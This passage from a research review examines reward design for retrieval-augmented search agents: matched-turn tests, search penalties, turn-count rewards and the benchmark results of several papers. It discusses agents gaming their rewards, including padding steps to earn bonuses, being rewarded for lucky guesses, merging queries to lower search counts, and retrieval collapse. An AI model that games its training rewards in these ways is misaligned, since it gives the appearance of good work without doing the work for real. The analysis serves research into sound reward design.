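None of these results compares agents that differ only in whether they received a coverage reward. A matched-turn test could do so. Suppose an outcome-only agent averages two searches per question, and an agent trained from the same model with a coverage reward averages four. The test would add three conditions to their normal runs:

1. Stop the deeper agent on each question after as many searches as the shallower agent made, then ask for an answer.
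2. Make the shallower agent continue until it has made as many searches as the deeper agent did on that question.
3. Let the shallower agent answer the question several times independently, until it has used as many tokens as one run of the deeper agent. Take its most common answer.

In this invented example, the shallower agent normally gets 40 percent of questions right and the deeper agent 46 percent. The rows show four possible outcomes.

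| Deeper agent, stopped early | Shallower agent, made to continue | Shallower agent, several attempts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 40 | 41 | Training improved the queries or the reading, and the extra turns add little |
| 41 | 46 | 42 | Extra searches help, and either agent can use them |
| 41 | 41 | 42 | Extra searches help, but only the deeper agent uses them well |
| 41 | 42 | 46 | Extra computation helps, but it does not have to be one long search |

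Raising the limit is not enough for the second condition. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen3's limit from 15 to 50 tool calls on 100 BrowseComp questions. Qwen3 made only slightly more calls, and its accuracy fell. They then told agents to explore further after answering. GLM-4.5 more than doubled its tool calls and its accuracy rose from 19 to 27 percent, while Qwen3's accuracy rose from 8 to 18 percent over several rounds. Further rounds brought smaller gains and eventually lowered accuracy. With only 100 questions, some of these changes could be due to chance.

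The instruction to continue can also change the answer, regardless of what the new searches return. To control for this, the researcher could give the shallower agent the same instruction with search disabled.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, forced agents to keep working until their context reached a set length. As this budget grew, answers to individual questions switched between right and wrong. Li and colleagues ran the agents from scratch at each budget, so an agent could also fail at a larger budget because it happened to take a different route. A matched-turn test could avoid some of this noise by continuing the shallower agent's saved trajectory several times for each question.

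Their statistical method would also suit the test. For each question, they subtract the score at the smaller budget from the score at the larger one, then average the differences. They estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions. For Qwen3-235B on 189 search questions, each increase in budget up to 112,000 tokens clearly improved the score, but the next increase, to 128,000, did not.

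### Repeated sampling at the same cost

The third condition needs a rule for choosing one answer, because a user doesn't know which attempt is right. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, at least one of 32 attempts by GLM-4.5 was correct for 67 percent of questions, but the most common answer was correct for only 40.8 percent. Comparing the deeper agent with the 67 percent figure would be unfair.

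Besides voting, an agent can use the extra tokens to check its answers. When Zeng and colleagues had the model check its candidate answers with new searches, accuracy with eight attempts rose from 35.7 to 45 percent with about 100 additional tool calls. Adding more attempts instead took about 560 to reach 40.8 percent. If the deeper agent uses its later searches for checking, a fair comparison should also let the shallower agent use tokens that way.

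Agents given the same number of tokens may run different numbers of searches, because a model usually rereads its history each time it writes. If every search adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that searches twice and then answers reads 0 + 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 retrieved tokens. One that searches four times reads 10,000. If reread tokens count the same as new ones, a single four-search attempt uses slightly more than three two-search attempts. Systems that store and reuse earlier computation make rereading cheaper, so the researcher should also report the result at actual prices.

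The best way to divide the tokens may be among a few attempts, rather than one long attempt or many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding and optimisation tasks in which a program scores every submission. Early in a session, agents often improved faster by continuing than by starting again, but later starting again was often faster. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions worked better than using them all in one session or splitting them across ten.

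Their comparison can keep the best submission from all attempts only because the program scores each one. For independent attempts that use the same resources, the best of n beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), so doubling the attempts gives a two-in-three chance of a better result. A search agent has no such score for its answers, so repeated sampling should help it less, and continuing one search may remain worthwhile for longer than continuing one attempt did on those tasks.

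## Experiments that stop paying for redundant searches

If a reward has taught an agent to make needless searches, a better reward should be able to remove them. If a redesigned reward halves an agent's searches and accuracy stays the same, the agent can manage without the searches it dropped, whereas a fall in accuracy would mean that at least some of them were useful.

This inference needs some care because the retrained agent is a different model. It may write better queries or recall more answers, and so skip a search that the old agent needed. Most of the baseline agents also learned from outcome rewards, and only one comparison involves anything close to a coverage reward, so the results mainly concern the redundant searching that outcome rewards allow.

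### Detecting needless and missing searches

*HiPRAG* has the agent write its reasoning as a series of labelled steps, each ending in a conclusion. A step either includes a search or relies on what the model already knows. If the final answer is correct and the format is valid,

reward = 1 + 0.4 × (good steps / all steps)

An attempt with a wrong answer gets at most 0.2, for its format, so searching efficiently earns nothing unless the answer is right.

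A step counts as good unless one of two detectors flags it. To find needless searches, the software has the same model answer the agent's query without a search tool. A judge model then compares this answer with the conclusion the agent drew after searching. If the two agree, the detector flags the search as needless. To find missing searches, a second judge checks the facts and logic of every step without a search, and treats an error as a sign that the agent should have searched.

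The detectors applied these definitions reliably in a manual check of 200 trajectories, correctly judging 98.3 percent of needless searches and 95.6 percent of missing ones. With much smaller judges, the figures were 96.5 and 92.5 percent, and an agent trained with them was only 0.7 percentage points less accurate.

However, the definition of a needless search is narrow. It depends on whether the model knew the fact beforehand, not on whether an earlier search had found it. In one example, a baseline agent searched for the performer of the song "Slow Down" twice in almost the same words and got the same three documents both times. If the model cannot name the performer from memory, the detector flags neither search. It does flag a search that confirms a correct belief, even if the agent had good reason to check.

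*HiPRAG* emphasises a reduction in over-search from more than 27 percent to 2.3 percent, using a baseline from earlier work. With the same 7-billion-parameter model and training algorithm, adding the bonus lowered the rate from 5.2 to 2.3 percent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 6.1 to 4.9 percent, searches per question fell from 2.45 to 1.75, and accuracy rose from 59.3 to 64.1 percent.

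These figures imply that the detector would not have flagged most of the dropped searches. At a rate of 6.1 percent, 2.45 searches include about 0.15 needless ones, but the agent dropped 0.70. This estimate is rough because the search count and the over-search rate may come from slightly different baselines. Still, accuracy rose, so the retrained agent evidently did not need the other dropped searches either. Some were probably repeats like the two "Slow Down" queries.

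The formula does not directly reward dropping redundant searches, since a correct attempt earns 1.4 whether it contains two good searches or four. It can even encourage padding. An attempt with one flagged search and one good step earns a bonus of 0.2, and adding two correct statements from memory raises the bonus to 0.3.

### Charging for searches after the agent has learned to search

Tang and colleagues, who found that redundant searches approached half of the total under an outcome reward, charge for searches directly. They first train on answer F1 alone until performance on validation questions stops improving. Only then do they add a penalty, which depends on eight attempts at each question, four of them with the search tool switched off:

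- If at least two of the four attempts without search are correct, the question counts as answerable from memory, and every search costs 0.05.
- If none of those four is correct but an attempt with search is, the agent pays 0.05 for each search beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

Only fully correct answers pay the penalty. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way with one trained on the outcome reward alone.

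| Benchmark | Searches, outcome only | Searches, with penalty | Accuracy, outcome only (%) | Accuracy, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.26 | 0.56 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| PopQA | 2.40 | 1.01 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| Natural Questions | 2.32 | 0.74 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA | 3.02 | 0.96 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3.86 | 1.18 | 49.2 | 45.9 |
| MuSiQue | 3.63 | 1.30 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
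| Bamboogle | 3.10 | 1.02 | 48.8 | 49.6 |

On the three single-hop benchmarks at the top, the agent ran 58 to 75 percent fewer searches and lost at most 0.6 points, so nearly all the searches it dropped were unnecessary. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, it ran about two thirds fewer searches and lost 2.7 to 4.0 points, so some of the dropped searches had been useful. The average loss of 1.5 points hides this difference. Even on HotpotQA, the outcome-only agent ran about 50 extra searches for each extra correct answer.

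The losses varied across models. With Qwen3-4B, the penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 3.5 points but raised it on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 3.1.

The agent may have replaced some of its searches with recall. It had no search tool in half of its training attempts, and the reward encouraged it to answer from memory in those attempts. It averaged 0.56 searches per question on TriviaQA, so it must have answered at least 44 percent of the questions without searching.

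It is also unclear how far the original problem shrank, because Tang and colleagues switched measures for the finished agents. The new measure, based on the one in *HiPRAG*, gave 15.4 percent for the outcome-only agent and 6.3 percent for the penalised one. These two figures can be compared with each other, but not with the earlier figure of half.

### Learning a sufficient depth for each question

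The right number of searches depends on the question and the model. *AutoSearch* reports a test in which models had to make a fixed number of searches. For a 14-billion-parameter model, one search was almost enough on Natural Questions, while accuracy on Bamboogle peaked at three searches and then declined. On Bamboogle, a 7-billion-parameter model did best with two searches, and a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving up to the largest number tested.

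To estimate this depth during training, the software asks the agent for a provisional answer after every search. The sufficient depth is the number of searches after which the provisional answer first matches the reference exactly. If that number is t, the first t searches together earn about

t × (0.4/t − 0.05) = 0.4 − 0.05t

and every later search costs 0.1. On a question with a sufficient depth of two, an agent earns 0.30 if it stops after two searches, 0.20 after three and 0.10 after four. If it never finds the answer, each search earns 0.025, which encourages it to keep trying.

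A separate quality reward pays for improvements in the provisional answer:

quality reward = F1 of the new provisional answer − best F1 so far

This works much like a reward for coverage gains, except that it measures progress by the answer instead of the documents. One comparison in *AutoSearch* is therefore especially relevant. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the quality reward but not the efficiency reward averaged 3.28 searches per question and 43.3 percent exact match. With both rewards, it averaged 1.36 searches and 44.3 percent, so the extra searches had not improved its accuracy.

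Without the efficiency reward, the agent also averaged 3.2 to 3.4 searches on every benchmark, whether or not the questions needed several facts. With the reward, the average ranged from 1.03 on Natural Questions to 1.83 on Bamboogle.

The quality reward was still useful. When the researchers removed it and kept the efficiency reward, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 50.5 to 43.2. A reward for progress can therefore improve answers while also encouraging needless searches. A penalty on late searches can remove many of those searches and keep the improvement in answers.

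### Scoring each decision to search

Another approach moves searches to where they help most. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, score each decision by how confident the model is in the conclusion that follows. They measure confidence by the average log-probability of the conclusion's tokens. Before training, they sampled 32 conclusions at each of 50,000 points in search trajectories and fitted a curve that converts confidence into an estimated chance of being right, which they call reliability. Each step then gets one of two scores:

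score without a search = reliability − reference level

score with a search = reliability with the results − reliability without them

The reference level is the reliability at the model's average confidence before training. The process reward is the average score over all steps, and the agent receives it whether or not its final answer is correct.

Suppose the reference level is 0.5. A step from memory with a reliability of 0.8 scores 0.3, and a search that raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.7 also scores 0.3, so the average is 0.3. If the agent then looks up something it already knows, and reliability rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, the average falls to 0.21. If the reward were the sum of the scores instead, the same search would raise it by 0.02.

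The average can also discourage a useful search, because any step that scores below the current average lowers it, even a search that finds a missing fact and raises reliability by 0.2. Because the score depends on confidence, a convincing false page can raise it. And since the curve stays fixed while training rewards confidence, the agent could become more confident than its accuracy justifies.

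The 7-billion-parameter agent made fewer searches than a new implementation of HiPRAG on single-hop questions (1.19 versus 1.51) and more on multi-hop questions (2.23 versus 2.09). A general reluctance to search would have lowered both counts. Sun, Wu and Mao also report higher accuracy on all seven benchmarks, although on 2WikiMultiHopQA the agent searched 9 percent more and gained only 0.1 points. The accuracy figures for HiPRAG are identical to those in the original HiPRAG paper, so they may not come from the new implementation used for the search counts.

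### Rewarding a range of turn counts

*SearchArt* (2026), a report from Huawei Cloud, sets a target range for search length. Its 27-billion-parameter agent browses the live web for up to 100 turns, and part of its reward depends only on how many turns it uses.

| Turns used | Turn reward |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 |
| 20 to 70 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −1 |

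The researchers set the upper limit after seeing that many overlong attempts in training consisted of repetitive searches that found little. The lower limit discourages premature answers. An agent that answered the Mother Love Bone question after two searches would get a turn reward below −0.9, but this project's synthetic search questions are much harder, with recorded trajectories of 20 to 149 turns.

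The turn reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. However, training uses only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so turn counts never determine the whole update, as they could in a group whose answers were all right or all wrong.

After training, the agent's average on BrowseComp rose from 34.1 to 37.6 turns. The median stayed at 20, and the increase came mostly from the longest searches. The 90th percentile rose from 81 to 98.8 turns, well into the range the reward penalises. *SearchArt* interprets this as greater persistence on hard questions. The agent had also learned from successful trajectories by stronger models, and there is no comparison run without the turn reward, so the reward's effect is unknown.

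The next table brings the main comparisons together.

| Design | Model size | Baseline | Searches before and after | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HiPRAG* | 3 billion | Outcome and format reward | 2.45 → 1.75 | 59.3 → 64.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | 3 billion | Outcome reward | 2.26 → 1.13 | 46.5 → 45.8 |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 billion | Outcome reward | 2.94 → 0.97 | 50.2 → 48.7 |
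| *AutoSearch* | 3 billion | Same design without the efficiency reward | 3.28 → 1.36 | 43.3 → 44.3 |
| *AutoSearch* | 7 billion | Search-R1 | 2.36 → 1.27 | 46.8 → 48.0 |
| Sun, Wu and Mao | 7 billion | HiPRAG | 1.76 → 1.64 | 67.2 → 69.3 |
| *SearchArt* | 27 billion | Model before training | 34.1 → 37.6 turns | 61.0 → 70.1 |

The last row shows accuracy on BrowseComp, with the earlier figure taken from the base model's report. The Huawei team tested both models itself on BrowseComp-Plus, where accuracy rose from 58.4 to 63.5 percent.

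Accuracy is comparable only within a row because *HiPRAG* accepts any answer that contains the reference, *AutoSearch* requires an exact match, and Tang and colleagues use a judge model. *AutoSearch* tested a 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent, which scored only 35.9 percent, and attributes the low score to too little searching. The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, the reference answer is "Yes" and the HiPRAG agent gives the same answer in a full sentence, which fails an exact match.

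### How penalties misfire

A penalty on searches can teach an agent to avoid searching before it has learned to search well. Suppose that, early in training, an agent answers 20 percent of questions correctly from memory and 25 percent after two searches. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each search subtracts 0.05, the two searches raise the expected reward by 0.05 but lower it by 0.10, so the agent does better without them. If it then stops searching, which is retrieval collapse, it loses the practice that might have raised its accuracy with search to 50 percent.

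Tang and colleagues saw something similar when they applied a fixed penalty. Searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of the outcome-only agent, and training collapsed around step 250. When they applied their question-dependent penalty from the start rather than later, the 3-billion-parameter agent made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, but its accuracy was 40.9 percent instead of 45.8. Two agents can search about equally often and still differ greatly in how well they choose when to search.

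Penalising only needless searches had a milder effect in *HiPRAG*. Accuracy fell from 59.3 percent with no process bonus to 58.8 percent, and the share of steps from memory that contained errors rose from 47.5 to 52.7 percent. Penalising only missing searches cut that share to 16.9 percent and raised accuracy to 63.3 percent, but slightly increased needless searching. The over-search rates for the version that penalised only needless searches need checking, because the paper lists identical values for the full method on all seven benchmarks.

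Penalties can also reward lucky guesses. In the method of Tang and colleagues, a question counts as answerable from memory if at least two of four attempts without search are correct. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that guesses at random passes this test 11 times out of 16, and is then penalized for every search on a question it knows nothing about.

The rule for the smallest sufficient number of searches has the same weakness. Suppose four attempts at the Mother Love Bone question are all correct. Three find both documents in two searches, and one guesses the band after its first search. The guess earns 1 and the others 0.95. The method compares attempts that use search only with other attempts that use search, so dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +1.73 for the guess and −0.58 for each properly supported answer. As with a small coverage bonus, the low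 weight does not make the update smaller when all the answers tie on correctness.

Tang and colleagues also tested other thresholds. Requiring only one correct attempt from memory lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 43.1 percent, which they attribute to the model searching too little. Requiring three or four should weaken the penalty, but accuracy still fell, to 43.7 and 43.0 percent. They attribute this to less stable estimates of which questions need a search. Differences this small could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

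An agent can also reduce its search count by combining several questions into one query. In one example from *AutoSearch*, the agent had to determine whether Umm Al-Tuyour, in Syria's Hama Governorate, and the village of Sharqliyya are in the same country, and it sent the whole question to the retriever. The results included a page on Sharqliyya but none titled Umm Al-Tuyour, and the agent concluded that both were in Syria. *AutoSearch* credits it with a more targeted search than a rival agent, which looked up the places separately and misread the results. The answer was correct, but the agent may have had evidence for the location of only one of the two places.

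*AutoSearch* does not report how often agents combine several searches into one query. Counting both the queries and the separate facts an agent requests in each one would show whether it had reduced its searching. Measuring evidence coverage would show whether the combined queries still found what the agent needed.

### Whether a short search is better evidence

An agent that stops early because searching lowers its reward is responding to an incentive, just like one that keeps searching because coverage is rewarded. Neither a fall nor a rise in search depth is therefore proof of better reasoning. When accuracy holds, a shorter search is preferable because it saves money, but it is little evidence of how the agent reached its answer.

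Another example from *AutoSearch* shows how little reasoning a short search may involve. The question asks what kind of actor Katie Sagona is known as, "because she was a child acting on stage or in motion pictures or television". The agent searched once, found pages about other actors, and answered "child actor". The answer was correct, but it was already in the question.

Search depth that varies with the question is stronger evidence of better problem solving than a low average. A habit of stopping early cannot explain why the agent in *AutoSearch* searched more on multi-hop benchmarks, or why the agent trained by Sun, Wu and Mao increased its searches there while cutting them elsewhere. But both agents learned from a mixture of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions differ in style as well as in the number of facts they require. An agent could learn to search once for one style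 and twice for the other. Comparing two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions from the same benchmark would reduce the differences in style.

The most direct test of a turn target would be to change it. Researchers could train one copy of the agent in *SearchArt* with full reward for 20 to 70 turns and another with full reward for 10 to 40, then give both the same questions. If the second agent used fewer turns and was just as accurate, the target would have set the length of the search, and the first agent's extra turns would not be evidence of deeper reasoning. If the second agent's accuracy fell mainly on questions that the first had solved late in its search, the longer range would have rewarded turns that some questions needed.
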